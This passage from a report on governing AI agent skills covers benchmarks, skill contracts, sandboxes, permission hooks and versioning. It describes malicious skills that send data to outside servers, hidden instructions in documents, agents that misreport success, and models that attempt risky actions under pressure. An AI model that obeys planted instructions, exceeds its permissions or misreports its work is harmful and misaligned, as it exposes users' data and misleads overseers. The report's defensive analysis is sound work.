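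Prose also undermines controls that work well for code. After the attacks, ClawHub began using hashes to block known malicious skills, but an attacker can have a model reword a page of instructions, which changes the hash but keeps the effect. A sentence such as "follow the current guidance on the tax office's website" creates a dependency that no manifest lists and lets text outside the signed folder direct the agent.

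Supporters of package controls can fairly reply that signatures and version pins never proved that code behaved well either. But they help a firm establish who published the invoice skill and which text it installed, and they make it harder for someone to replace that text unnoticed. If the publisher replaces the two-percent threshold with "ask a human if the difference seems important", the new release can have a valid signature, an exact version and no vulnerable dependencies, yet its effect depends on how the firm's model interprets "important".

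## The case for governing skills by tested behaviour

A firm can test how its model applies the instruction "ask a human if the difference seems important" by giving the agent an invoice three percent above its purchase order and checking whether it asks. Another view of governance starts from such trials and holds that approval should cover what an agent does with a skill, which depends on the model, the host agent and the task as well as on the skill's files.

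### What SkillsBench measured

Much of the evidence comes from *SkillsBench*, the benchmark behind the figures that Jiang and colleagues cited on curated and self-written skills. Its current edition (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, office work and natural science. Each task has its own isolated computing environment, instructions written by a person, one or more skills, and a test program that checks the result without relying on a model's judgement. The skills must help with a whole class of problems and may not contain the answer to the task. The instructions never name the skills, so the agent has to notice and load them itself.

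Li and colleagues ran every task three times with the skills and three times without, on 18 combinations of model and host agent, for a total of 9,396 runs. Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. This 16.6-point gain is close to the one in the earlier edition, which used 86 tasks and seven combinations. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. The gain also depended on the host agent. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Anthropic's Claude Code but only 11.1 in OpenHands, an open-source host agent.

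On three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agent write its own skills, then attempt the task using only those. Pass rates fell 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points below the rates without skills, a much larger loss than in the earlier edition. Some of this loss comes from the procedure, since agents sometimes never found the skills they had written, and writing them took effort away from the task. But some of the skills also contained errors stated with confidence.

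The larger loss doesn't show that newer models write worse skills, because the editions differ in both tasks and models. Tests evidently need version numbers as much as skills do. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns against comparing scores across editions, noting that the current task set shares only 79 tasks with one earlier 86-task snapshot and that some of those 79 have changed.

A deployer should expect a gain of less than 16.6 points, because reviewers had rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and someone had already picked relevant skills for the rest. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) call this an upper bound in *SkillBuffBench*, since a working agent has to choose from a library in which most skills are irrelevant to the task. Their benchmark includes this choice, but they published its design before they had any results. Li and colleagues also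 acknowledge that skills add text to the context, and that they did not compare skills with an equal length of irrelevant text.

### One file, different results

Even in SkillsBench, average pass rates fell on 13 of the 87 tasks when agents had the skills. In the cases Li and colleagues examined, the skill prescribed a needlessly heavy procedure, replaced a better method the agent would have used without it, or relied on software the agent could not debug.

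Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, ran the same tasks and skills on three models in each of three host agents. They define a skill's utility as

$$\Delta_c = P_c(\text{skill}) - P_c(\text{no skill}),$$

where $c$ is one pairing of a model with a host agent and $P_c$ is its pass rate on a fixed set of tasks. A skill therefore has a separate utility for each pairing. Averaged over all tasks, the utility was positive for all nine, between 4.6 and 19.5 points. On 32 of the 87 tasks, however, the same skills helped some pairings and hurt others.

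Each condition had three runs, so a single lucky run counts as a gain, and some of those 32 reversals are probably due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the reversal on an exam-scheduling task. In the Codex host agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded in all three runs without the skills and ran out of time in all three with them. The skills favoured integer programming, an exact optimisation method. In one of the runs with the skills, the model set up the problem incorrectly, then kept debugging the search until time ran out. GPT-5.5, also in Codex, passed all three runs with the same skills. When its solver stopped in one run, it switched to a simpler method that the task allowed.

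A skill that suits a strong model can also mislead a weaker one by leaving out steps that the strong model fills in for itself. *Skill Transfer* (2026) reports that such a skill lowered GPT-5.4 mini's pass rate on a set of spreadsheet tasks from 48.0 to 39.5 percent. Adapting skills to the weaker model reversed such losses. The stronger GPT-5.4 also improved, from 67.5 percent with the original skill to 76.5 or 81.3 percent with versions adapted for weaker models. So a firm may not need a separate copy of each skill for each model, but it does need to test each skill on the model it uses. If it moved its invoice skill to a cheaper model, the pin, the hash and the signature would all remain valid while the agent's behaviour changed.

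Aggregate results can hide this too. In *EconSkills* (2026), a matched skill raised web agents' success rate from 41.0 to 49.3 percent over 300 paired runs. Across those pairs, 46 failures became successes and 21 successes became failures. Ordinary variation between runs explains some of these changes, but a firm would want to examine the 21 new failures before approving the skill.

### A contract for the invoice skill

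Before anyone can test a skill, someone has to write down what it should do. A skill contract records when the skill applies, what it may change, when it must involve a person, and how to tell whether it worked.

Liu (2026), in *Contractual Skills*, keeps the contract in SKILL.md, as labelled sections that people can review and agents can read. The full template has 14 of them, including required inputs, allowed and forbidden actions, points of human approval, evidence, output and final checks. Song, Pu and Zhao (2026), in *SkillOps*, write contracts for software to process, in the form

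$$s = (P, O, A, V, F).$$

Here $P$ is the precondition, $O$ the operation, $A$ the artifact it produces, $V$ a validator that checks the artifact, and $F$ the set of known failure modes. If $V$ is empty, nothing checks the skill's output before another skill uses it, which Song and colleagues call a validation gap.

A short contract for the invoice skill could combine the two:

| Part | Terms |
| --- | --- |
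| Preconditions | The document is a supplier's invoice, and the purchase-order tool works. |
| Permitted effects | Read the invoice and purchase orders; create one draft bill. No payments, emails or changes to supplier records. |
| Human approval | Ask if no purchase order matches, or if the amounts differ by more than two percent. |
| Output | A draft bill with the supplier, date, amount, tax and order number. |
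| Acceptance tests | One percent over the order: one draft. Three percent over: a question and no draft. Same invoice twice: still one draft. Invoice containing the words "already approved, pay today": no payment. |
| Known failures | Credit notes; invoices that cover several orders. |
| Tested with | Skill hash, model, host agent and tool versions. |

Neither proposal includes the last row, but the results of Cheng and colleagues suggest that a contract needs it. Without it, nobody can tell whether a passed test still applies after the firm changes models.

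*Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) recommends giving the checks to a separate verifier, because an agent can wrongly report that it succeeded. For the invoice skill, the verifier could be a script that counts the draft bills in a test account instead of reading the agent's closing message. The firm then has to trust and maintain the script, which might fail a correct run because the accounting software renamed a field.

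The evidence that contracts improve behaviour is mixed. In Liu's first experiment, eight models attempted 15 invented office and coding tasks. Skills in contract form scored higher than short skills on every model. But compared with skills written in ordinary prose with similar information, they scored slightly higher on six models and slightly lower on two. The averages in this second comparison were all above 4.8, and no model's two averages differed by more than 0.081 points. The content of the skills apparently mattered much more than their headings.

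Liu then rewrote eight public skills as contracts and tested both versions on 48 tasks with six models. The rate of critical errors fell from 8.3 percent with the originals to 1.3 percent with the contracts. In 1,152 paired comparisons, the contract scored higher in 496, the original scored higher in 71, and the two tied in 585. This is a larger practical effect, but the experiment didn't include a prose version with the same added information, so the improvement could again come from that information rather than the contract format. Even so, writing a contract may prompt authors to add the information.

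Song and colleagues tested their contracts on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in text. Their planner uses the contracts to connect skills whose inputs and outputs fit. It completed 79.5 percent of tasks, compared with 70.6 percent for the best alternative. Without the internal contract structure, its score fell to 72.2 percent. Song and colleagues also ran their maintenance program, which merges duplicates and repairs or retires faulty skills, on libraries for seven other agents. Those agents gained between 0 and 2.9 points. Contracts seem to help most when the agent's own planning uses them, which the Agent Skills format doesn't require. The experiment also gave the planner the correct task details, such as which object to move, which real deployments may not provide.

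### Admitting a change only on evidence

A skill that passes its tests today may need changing tomorrow, and agents increasingly propose such changes from their own experience. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsVote*, describe a system that decides which of these lessons should enter a shared library. For the invoice skill, it would work roughly as follows:

1. **Profile the skill.** SkillsVote records what environment a skill needs, how good it is and whether anyone can verify its results. For verifiable skills, it also generates test tasks. Liu and colleagues profiled more than a million open-source skills in this way.
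2. **Recommend skills for the task.** A separate agent searches the library, reads the promising skills in full and passes on a small set with a short usage guide. It might choose the invoice skill and leave out a similar one for customer refunds.
3. **Divide the run into subtasks.** Each subtask has one objective, one main source of evidence about success and at most one associated skill. Matching the purchase order would be one subtask and checking the tax another.
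4. **Attribute the result.** For each subtask, the system decides whether the outcome came from the skill, the agent's own exploration, the environment or a faulty success signal. If the accounting software was down, the failure does not count against the skill. If the agent found that purchase orders sometimes omit the supplier's prefix, the discovery belongs to the agent.
5. **Admit or reject the lesson.** Only a successful subtask with a reusable discovery can lead to a change. The system merges matching discoveries, then makes the smallest justified edit to the skill, creates a new skill, or does nothing. The missing prefix could become a new instruction, whereas one supplier's order number could not.

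The fourth step is less reliable than a SkillsBench comparison because it infers causes from the record of a run instead of repeating the task without the skill. The fifth step is deliberately conservative. People can use a failure to diagnose a skill but not to justify changing it, so a bad instruction may remain until an agent succeeds by working around it.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on two programming benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks, and each score is an average of five attempts. The public part of SWE-Bench Pro has 731 problems from real software projects, each attempted once. The table gives the percentage each model solved in the Codex host agent.

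| Benchmark and model | No skills | Library built during the test | Library from earlier tasks | 10,000 curated public skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.2 | 51.1 | 53.7 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.4 mini | 51.7 | 52.8 | 57.5 | 55.7 |
| Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.5 | 79.8 | 80.7 | 81.2 | 78.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 47.6 | 50.3 | not tested | 44.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.4 mini | 46.9 | 49.5 | not tested | 48.4 |
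| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 59.6 | not tested | 56.1 |

Libraries that SkillsVote built during the test produced small gains of 0.9 to 2.6 points on Terminal-Bench and 1.2 to 2.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. For GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, that is about nine more problems solved out of 731 on a single attempt. The library built from earlier, related tasks did better, adding up to 7.8 points. The curated public skills lowered the score in three of six cases, even though SkillsVote selected which ones the agent saw, so human curation alone evidently doesn't make a skill safe to add.

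The best comparison for judging the admission rule is with a simpler method that turned completed runs into skills without attributing the results. SkillsVote beat that method in five of the six cases, by up to 5.2 points, and matched it in the other. The rule may not explain the whole difference, because the two methods also store different material. Both benchmarks supply automatic tests of success, which an accounts department would have to write itself.

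*SkillWiki* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) adds a procedure for releasing changes, modelled on code review. Every proposed edit begins as a candidate change, separate from the released skill. The system takes a snapshot and produces a structured diff, which sorts the differences into changes to the interface, implementation, dependencies and tests, and it flags any that might break existing uses. The change is then reviewed and released as a new version, and the old version stays available in case it needs to be restored.

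Suppose the publisher who raised the invoice skill's threshold to five percent also changed the three-percent test to match. A structured diff would list the altered test separately, so a reviewer could see that the new version passes only because the test changed. However, SkillWiki's own agents do this review by default. People can intervene at any stage and overrule the agents, but no release has to wait for them. A firm would probably want to require a person's approval for any change to the permitted effects or acceptance tests.

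Huang and colleagues offer little evidence that the review works. They fed 125 documents, scripts and other items into the system and obtained 99 candidate skills, all of which became governed skills. The trial therefore doesn't show that the review can stop a bad candidate. They also followed one skill from creation to archiving, but didn't measure whether agents performed better with the skills the system maintained.

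### The cost of testing and the trouble with judges

The main objection to governing by behaviour is the amount of testing it needs. Take a team like the one in Vaughan's example, with twenty skills on four agent products. If it wrote ten test tasks for each skill and ran each task three times with the skill and three times without, it would need

$$20 \times 4 \times 10 \times 3 \times 2 = 4{,}800$$

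runs, before testing any skills in combination. A new model would make many of them out of date.

Three runs per task are also too few to catch rare failures reliably. An agent that fails to ask for approval one time in ten would pass three independent trials about 73 percent of the time, since $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. The team would need 29 trials of that rule alone to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once.

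Using a model to score the results saves human labour but makes them less trustworthy. In Liu's experiment with public skills, both judge models also scored their own answers. Liu accepts that model judges cannot replace expert reviewers. In the first experiment, an automatic checker found all the required sections in GPT-5.5's 30 contract-based answers, but Liu had designed it to look for the sections that the contracts requested. Li's survey of 124 papers concludes that the quality of the verifier materially affects results when models learn to use skills through reinforcement learning. A poor judge could therefore do lasting damage if its scores also determine which changes enter a library.

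Proponents can reply that a deployer needs test results only for the combinations of skill and model it runs, and can focus its testing where mistakes are most serious. Liu recommends the full contract for work such as contract review and customer commitments, and says that a one-off, low-risk task may not justify it. Many tests also don't need a person or a model to judge the result. A script could check all four acceptance tests for the invoice skill, although a skill for writing tactful letters to suppliers would need a person or a model to assess the tone.

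Methods that need less computation can narrow down which skills to test. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) describes a score, computed only from skill descriptions and task instructions, that identified the more useful half of a skill library in advance. Cheng and colleagues had a model compare the operations a task required with those each skill supported. Choosing skills this way raised pass rates by 4.4 to 5.8 points over choosing by general relevance. SkillOps can check a library of 2,000 skills in under a second with almost no calls to a model. However, its rules may miss conflicts of meaning, and it needs records from earlier runs to identify which skills fail.

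This reply is convincing for a firm that knows its own models and tasks, but much less so for a public registry, whose operators can't know where people will use a skill. A publisher could supply the contract, the test tasks and results for a few common models, and deployers could then repeat the important tests on their own systems.

Testing also doesn't stop an agent from breaking the contract later. In a third experiment, Liu pressured eight models to use simulated tools for risky actions. They made 42 attempts without a skill, 4 with a short skill, 8 with a long prose skill and 6 with a contract. Claude Opus 4.7 made more attempts with the contract than without a skill. The attempts failed only because the simulated tools blocked them.

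## The case for limiting what a skill can do at run time

Some security engineers expect any review to miss some bad skills, so they want the host agent to restrict what each skill can reach. They think this control belongs in a program outside the model, which the skill's text cannot override. Such a program stopped the agents in Liu's last experiment.

CertiK's *Skill Scanning Is Not a Security Boundary* argued in March 2026 for limiting what skills can do at run time, with ClawHub and the OpenClaw agent in mind. A publisher can rewrite a harmful script so that it does the same thing but no longer matches a scanner's patterns. A model that reviews skills may notice when the files don't fit the stated purpose, but it is worse at finding an exploitable bug in a skill that otherwise looks ordinary. CertiK points to Apple, which reviews apps but also relies on its operating system to isolate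 them. It recommends that agent platforms run third-party skills by default in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to the rest of the computer, and enforce separate permissions for each skill. OpenClaw already had a sandbox, but using it was optional.

CertiK sells security services and promotes its own skill scanner on the same page. But its premise has support from OpenClaw, which admitted, in a statement quoted by Jiang and colleagues, that the virus scanning it had added to ClawHub was "not a silver bullet".

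### Declaration and enforcement

A publisher can declare in a file that a report-writing skill needs access to two folders and nothing else. This declaration protects the deployer only if a program blocks access to everything else. Agent Skills doesn't require products that read its experimental `allowed-tools` field to do this.

In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, the tools listed in the field run without a permission prompt during the turn that invokes the skill, and every other tool remains callable under the user's ordinary settings. A report skill that lists only the file-reading tool could therefore still lead the agent to send a web request. The field can only loosen the controls, and the skill's publisher writes it. Anthropic warns that a skill in a code repository can use the field to obtain broad access, even in an automated run in a folder the user has never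 marked as trusted.

The pre-approval ends with the user's next message, but the skill's instructions stay in the context. The agent may keep following them, but the usual approval prompts apply again.

Claude Code also has a `disallowed-tools` field, which removes tools while a skill is active. It helps an honest publisher prevent accidents, but a dishonest one can leave it out. A deployer can set firmer limits with deny rules, which block a tool for all skills, and an organisation can also make Claude Code ignore `allowed-tools` in project and personal skills.

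*Harnessing Agent Skills* treats a skill's declaration as one input to the host agent's permission decision. The host must then enforce that decision on every route by which the skill's code can run. When the researchers applied this principle to two agent products, Deep Agents and Hermes Agent, they found a shell route that the rules on file tools did not cover. An agent whose file tool is blocked from opening a payroll file might therefore still read it by running a shell command.

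### How a permission check works

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a permission system for skills, modelled partly on Android's. The system uses hooks, which are programs that a host agent runs at fixed points, such as the start of a session or just before a tool call.

1. A manifest lists the capabilities a skill needs, such as reading files or sending data to the web, with limits such as "only in this folder".
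2. Before each tool call, the hook translates the call into one of these capabilities. The same manifest can therefore serve products that name their tools differently.
3. The hook compares the capability with the session's policy and allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. The user can allow it once, allow it for the session or deny it. Approval for the session keeps the manifest's limits, so it cannot widen access to other folders.
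4. If the call is a shell command, a second, read-only agent inspects the command and any scripts it runs, and infers what they would do. SkillGuard blocks the command if this analysis fails.

The last step makes enforcement depend on a model again, because the hook receives only a request to run a script and something has to work out what the script does. A sandbox avoids this problem for scripts. If the environment has no network connection, a script cannot upload anything, however its author disguised the code. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes a strict version in which a skill has no "ambient authority", meaning it can use a file or service available to the computer only if someone has given it that particular capability.

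Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on 50 skills, each with two malicious variants, in three host agents running smaller models. With SkillGuard, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 35.3 to 20.7 percent when the malicious instruction blended into the skill's normal procedure, and from 36.7 to 18.0 percent when it was obvious. The agents' success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 87.1 to 80.6 percent. All of that loss was in Codex, which completed 32 of 41 tasks instead of 40. SkillGuard also used about a quarter more tokens.

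These figures could be too low or too high for real use. The researchers automatically approved every request that the manifest covered, whereas a real user might have refused some. But they also wrote the manifests, basing them on the safe versions of the skills. A malicious publisher would write its own manifest and could declare that the skill needs web access. Someone would then have to ask why a report skill needs to upload files, so the permission list still depends on a review, though of a much shorter document.

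### A report skill with two folders

Suppose the firm installs a skill that writes its monthly sales report. The skill reads figures from a folder called `sales`, runs a bundled script to draw charts, and saves the result in `reports`. It needs no network access.

The firm can run the script in a container, a common kind of sandbox, that contains only these two folders, with `sales` set to read-only and no network connection. This doesn't restrict the agent itself, which needs a connection if its model runs on a remote server. If the skill's instructions told the agent to upload the report with its own web tool, the container would be irrelevant. The host therefore has to apply the same limits to the agent's tool calls while the skill is in use. With both in place, the results would be:

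| Attempted action | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Read this month's figures in `sales` | Allowed |
| Save the new report in `reports` | Allowed |
| Change a figure in `sales` | Refused |
| Open the payroll folder | Refused |
| Upload the report to a website | Refused |
| Download a chart library the script lacks | Refused, although harmless |
| Overwrite last month's report | Allowed |
| Leave a loss-making region out of the report | Allowed |

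The last two rows show the limits of this approach. The skill needs permission to write in `reports`, and that permission allows misleading reports as well as accurate ones. The skill could also put a link in the report that sends figures to a stranger when a reader clicks on it. The firm could stop the overwriting by letting the skill create files but not replace them. Finding the missing region, however, would require checking the report against the sales figures.

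Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on malicious variants of a skill for editing Word documents. One variant added a "backup" script that sent the document to an outside server. SkillGuard blocked it because the skill's manifest did not list permission to send data to the web. Another variant contained an instruction to replace politically sensitive words. This needed only the permissions of any editing job, so SkillGuard had no basis for blocking it.

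### What Google and Microsoft provide

Google Cloud lets administrators control skills with rules written in plain language. When an agent built with Google's Agent Development Kit tries to load a skill or run one of its scripts, a "semantic governance policy" intercepts the call and checks it against these rules. One example rule in the documentation forbids loading any skill that can send messages or write to external systems once the conversation contains text from incoming email, web pages or uploaded documents. Such text might contain hidden instructions, and the rule prevents the agent from loading a skill to carry them out.

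This rule would be safe but awkward for the firm. The supplier's invoice is itself an uploaded document, so after reading it the agent could not load the skill for writing to suppliers, and might not even be able to load the invoice skill, which writes to the accounts. Google's other example, which lets the agent install only four named JavaScript packages, is easier to apply consistently because a program can check a package against a list, whereas deciding whether a skill "can send messages" takes judgment.

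Microsoft added script execution to its Agent Framework for Python in March 2026, with an option to require human approval (*What's New in Agent Skills*, 2026). In the stable release in July, loading a skill, reading its extra files and running its scripts all require approval by default, according to *Agent Skills for Python Is Now Released* (2026). Developers can also show each agent or customer only part of a shared skill library.

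Microsoft's framework runs scripts differently depending on how the skill is packaged. It passes scripts from a skill folder to a runner that the developer must supply, and the developer is responsible for sandboxing, resource limits and audit logging. Scripts from skills written as Python code run in the same process as the agent. The framework gives developers a place to attach a sandbox, but it offers little protection if the runner they supply is carelessly built.

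### Trust tiers

A host agent could apply the tightest limits to every skill, but it would then treat a script from the firm's own accountant like one from a stranger. Jiang and colleagues propose four tiers of trust:

- **Tier 1:** the agent sees only the skill's name and description.
- **Tier 2:** it can also read the instructions.
- **Tier 3:** it can act on them, with approval for each action or inside a sandbox.
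- **Tier 4:** it can act without asking, within preset limits and under monitoring.

Untrusted skills start in the first tier and need evidence of provenance to rise. A skill that behaves reliably over several supervised runs can move to the fourth tier, and a single safety violation should move it down. The host has to make these decisions because, if the agent made them, a skill's author could write a description to persuade the agent to promote the skill.

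Jiang and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty with the second tier. The instructions can influence the agent's next tool call once it has read them, so "read only" is a real restriction only if the host blocks tools in the meantime or requires separate approval for them.

Promoting a skill for good behaviour also has a weakness. The record covers only the version that earned it, and a malicious publisher could wait until the skill reached the top tier, then release a harmful update. A cautious host would return each new version to supervised execution.

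Claude Code already treats skills differently depending on where they come from and where they run. A SKILL.md file can include shell commands that Claude Code runs before the model reads the text. On a user's own machine, Claude Code can run these commands from local skills but doesn't run them from skills downloaded from the user's claude.ai account. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, it runs commands from both kinds of skill because each session has its own isolated container, so running them requires less trust in the skill.

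### Prompts, broad access and shared contexts

Controls that require repeated approval tend not to last. Under Microsoft's defaults, the report skill would need three approvals to load its instructions, read a template and draw its charts before anyone saw a report. Microsoft's own sample code turns off the first two. CertiK concedes that users will often abandon a sandbox that requires repeated approval or breaks common skills. Claude Code now has an "auto mode", in which Anthropic says a classifier reviews actions instead of the user. Sessions on three of Anthropic's subscription plans now start in this mode.

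This is a better argument against prompts than against limits. The report skill's container always blocks access to the payroll folder, so no prompt is needed. The firm could keep prompts for actions that are permitted but serious, such as sending a report to a customer. A classifier can further reduce the number of prompts, but it can make mistakes, so using it within a fixed limit is safer than using it instead of one.

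Many useful skills need access to far more than two folders. Pan and colleagues examined 1,260 public skills, of which 784 contained instructions for the agent to act on a specific resource. About three quarters of the permissions they classified were in their two most powerful categories, "dangerous" and "system". One skill for building web applications browsed the web, called an MCP tool, installed packages, used outside services, edited source code and ran server processes, so a list that permitted all of this would block very little.

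Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, reply that the limit should follow the user's task, not just the skill. They call an action $a$ over-privileged for a request $p$ when

$$\text{type}(a) \in \mathcal{T} \;\land\; \big(\neg\,\text{Auth}_p(a) \lor \text{Unnec}(a,p)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is a set of sensitive actions, such as sending data out or running commands. $\text{Auth}_p(a)$ means that the request authorises the action, and $\text{Unnec}(a,p)$ means that the task would still succeed without it. For example, a skill called deep-work was meant to record a user's working sessions locally and chart them, but it also included instructions to send the report, details of the computer and its command history to an outside Telegram account. Someone who asks to see last week's chart has not authorised sending any of this, although sending the report would be fine if they had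 asked for it.

Wu and colleagues found over-privileged actions in 6,590 of 68,312 public skills, or nearly one in ten. They altered skills so that these actions could run only when the task required them. This cut the number of over-privileged actions by 88.56 percent, and the agents still completed every legitimate task in the test. So some broad access is unnecessary, at least for a given request. However, the method changes the skill's files, so a publisher's signature on the original would no longer match. When the action is written as an instruction instead of code, the new condition presumably also depends on the model following it.

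Narrower permissions help when a skill does need access. Pan and colleagues suggest listing the web addresses a skill may contact. That would stop a request to an unlisted server, but probably not another attack in their tests, in which an email skill forwarded the whole inbox to an outsider through the service it normally used. A limit on recipients might have stopped that attack. Somebody has to write these detailed rules, and agents are not yet reliable at it. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites a benchmark, AuthBench, on which coding agents often left out permissions they needed and included unnecessary ones.

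Per-skill permissions also assume that the host knows which skill caused an action. Suppose the agent has loaded both the report skill and the letter skill, which is for writing to suppliers, and then emails the sales figures to a supplier. The letter skill has permission to send email, but the report skill, the user or the model itself may have prompted this one. A log can show which texts were in the context and which tool the agent called. According to *Harnessing Agent Skills*, such records show that a skill and an action are associated, not that the skill caused the action. SkillGuard checks actions against one policy for the session, to which every loaded skill contributes, so it would apparently allow the email.

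One answer is to apply the same limit whichever skill caused the action. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) proposes that when several skills are loaded for the same request, the host should by default deny any permission they do not all share. The host would then block the email, but it would also block the supplier letters, because the report skill has no permission to send anything. The firm could instead run each skill in a separate session with its own permissions. The session for letters would have no access to the `sales` folder, and the host would not need to work out which skill prompted the action. The sessions would still have to exchange results, and a summary from the report session could carry the figures, or an instruction to send them, into the session that can email.

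## What a version number tells the deployer

Each scan report, test result and permission list applies to one version of a skill. When the skill changes, someone has to decide whether they still hold, and a new version number is often the only sign that a review is needed. Engineers who treat skills as packages want the number to identify exactly what the firm approved. People who govern skills by tested behaviour object that the number identifies a set of files, while the firm cares about what its agent does with them.

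### One changed sentence

Suppose the maker of the firm's accounting software has an MCP server that offers two tools for finding purchase orders. In a new release, the maker rewrites the description of one of them.

| Tool | Inputs | Old description | New description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `find_open_order` | supplier, order number | Finds an open purchase order. | Finds an open purchase order. |
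| `search_orders` | supplier, order number | Searches past purchase orders for an audit. | Finds any purchase order, open or closed. |

Both tools keep the same code and schema, which formally defines a tool's inputs. `search_orders` has always covered open and closed orders.

The invoice skill tells the agent to find the matching purchase order. With the old tool descriptions, the model calls `find_open_order`. If a supplier mistakenly resends last month's invoice, the tool returns nothing because that order is already closed, and the agent asks a human. With the new description, the model may prefer `search_orders` because it appears to cover more. That tool finds the closed order, the amounts agree, and the agent saves a second bill for the same goods without any program reporting an error.

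If the server was at version 2.3.1, semantic versioning gives its maker three choices: 2.3.2 for a compatible fix, 2.4.0 for a compatible addition, and 3.0.0 for a change that breaks existing uses. A maker who thinks of descriptions as documentation will choose 2.3.2, and a program that compares schemas won't flag it. Version 2.4.0 fits poorly because the server can do nothing new. For the firm, the right number is 3.0.0. Lane agrees, citing a developer called minherz who considers such a rewrite a breaking change regardless of whether the schema changes. Lane wants publishers to give as much notice of a new description as of a new schema.

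But the maker could hardly have known that 3.0.0 was right. It doesn't know which skills and models its customers use, and another model might have kept calling `find_open_order`. Cheng and colleagues found that the same skill could help one pairing of model and host agent but hurt another, and the effects of a tool description may well vary just as much. If so, the same edit can be a breaking change for one customer and harmless for the next, and no single number is right for both. The maker could raise the first part for every rewording to be safe, but then a corrected comma would change the number in the same way as a new rule, and deployers would soon ignore such changes.

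Semantic versioning can also exaggerate a change, because renaming an input calls for a new first number even if every agent copes with it.

A content hash changes with every rewording, even one the maker considers trivial. For a remote server, the host agent would have to compute the hash from the list of tools it receives, because the firm never has the server's files. The hash would show only that something had changed. The firm would learn about the second bill from the acceptance test that submits the same invoice twice. The version number is meant to help the firm decide when to repeat that test, but a firm going by 2.3.2 would probably skip it.

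Compatibility rules fit skills even less well than tools, because most skills have no schema. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Skill Market*, examined 11,497 software-engineering skills from four marketplaces. They classed only 13.6 percent as scripts, libraries or applications, and 63.8 percent as instructional text with no other engineering assets, so any change to those skills is a change of wording.

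### How publishers use version numbers

The public MCP Registry requires publishers to give each publication a unique version string that cannot change afterwards. It recommends semantic versioning and prohibits ranges such as "any version from 1.2 up".

In August 2026, Lane counted 66,954 publication records for 20,359 servers in the whole registry. Of the version strings, 96.9 percent were valid semantic versions, which he considers near-total compliance with a recommendation that nobody enforces. Publishers can still choose the wrong number, though, because both 2.3.2 and 3.0.0 in the example above are valid strings.

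Lane also found that 59.5 percent of the servers, about 12,100, had published exactly once. The remaining 8,200 or so account for nearly 55,000 records, between six and seven each. A server with a single publication could be finished, abandoned or new. It could also have changed a good deal since publishing, because the registry doesn't hold the code and the operator of a remote server could rewrite its tools without publishing anything.

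According to Lane, the registry's version rules only distinguish publications from one another and establish which is newest. He found no policy, field or convention for changes to the tools. Of 61,097 MCP tools he had catalogued, 58,937 had a prose description. He advises publishers to give the set of tools its own version number. Many servers are a layer over an older programming interface, and if they inherit that interface's version number, it will not reflect a rewritten tool description.

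Skill publishers appear to release new versions rarely. Of the four marketplaces that Cao and colleagues studied, only ClawHub supplied version information. They found 969 software-engineering skills there with a single version and describe this as the usual case. Twelve skills had more than 20 versions, and the maximum was 72. The researchers read some of the longest histories and found that some publishers had developed the skill, others had mainly improved its documentation, and others had repeatedly released nearly the same thing. A deployer therefore can't take a high version number as a sign of maturity.

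Cao and colleagues collected their data in June 2026, and marketplace activity had increased sharply only after December 2025. Many of the single-version skills may have been too new to need a second release. They also found their sample by searching for software-engineering terms, so accounting skills could have quite different histories.

### What happens to a copy

A version number in a registry doesn't help a firm that can't tell which version its copy came from. Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026), in *From Registry to Repository*, followed skills after people copied them. They took 18,463 skills with at least 20 installs each from the registry skills.sh, and 23,199 skills from 5,876 GitHub project repositories with at least ten stars each. They matched copies to originals by name and text similarity.

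Of the 2,462 copies found among software-engineering skills, people had adopted 1,841 almost word for word. They had changed 1,167 of the 2,462 (47.4 percent) after adoption and left the other 1,295 untouched. For 40.2 percent of the untouched copies, the publisher had since updated the original, but the copy had never received the update. In another 689 cases, both the copy and the original had changed, and 429 of those copies had diverged from the original instead of incorporating the publisher's revision.

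An untouched copy behaves like a pinned one, though perhaps nobody decided to pin it. Its owner misses bad updates as well as good ones. The count doesn't show how much harm the missed updates did, because a security fix and a punctuation fix count the same. The owner also usually lacks a record of the copy's version. Gao and colleagues found a `metadata` block, where a version would go, in only about 13 percent of the registry skills and 10 percent of those in project repositories. Of the 188 adapted copies whose edits the researchers classified, 33 had changes to provenance or distribution details, and in these the adopters tended to remove licences and claims of authorship.

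The same study gives some idea of how often an ordinary edit could alter an agent's behaviour. The researchers compared the first and last versions of 256 skills that projects had written for themselves and later changed. The projects had changed the workflow in 38.4 percent of these skills and hard constraints on the agent in 27.8 percent. They had changed layout or wording in about 31 percent, and some skills could fall into several groups. A deployer who sees only that the hash has changed can't tell which kind of edit was made.

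The matching method behind these figures misses copies that people renamed or rewrote heavily, and the sample contains only public projects. The researchers stopped tracking changes on May 4, 2026, less than seven months after Anthropic introduced the format. A company with a central skill library might do better, or it might have the same problem in private projects that researchers can't count.

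### A pin that nobody checked

A firm that wants more certainty than a version number gives can pin a skill to a commit. This works only if the host agent installs the files from that commit and no others.

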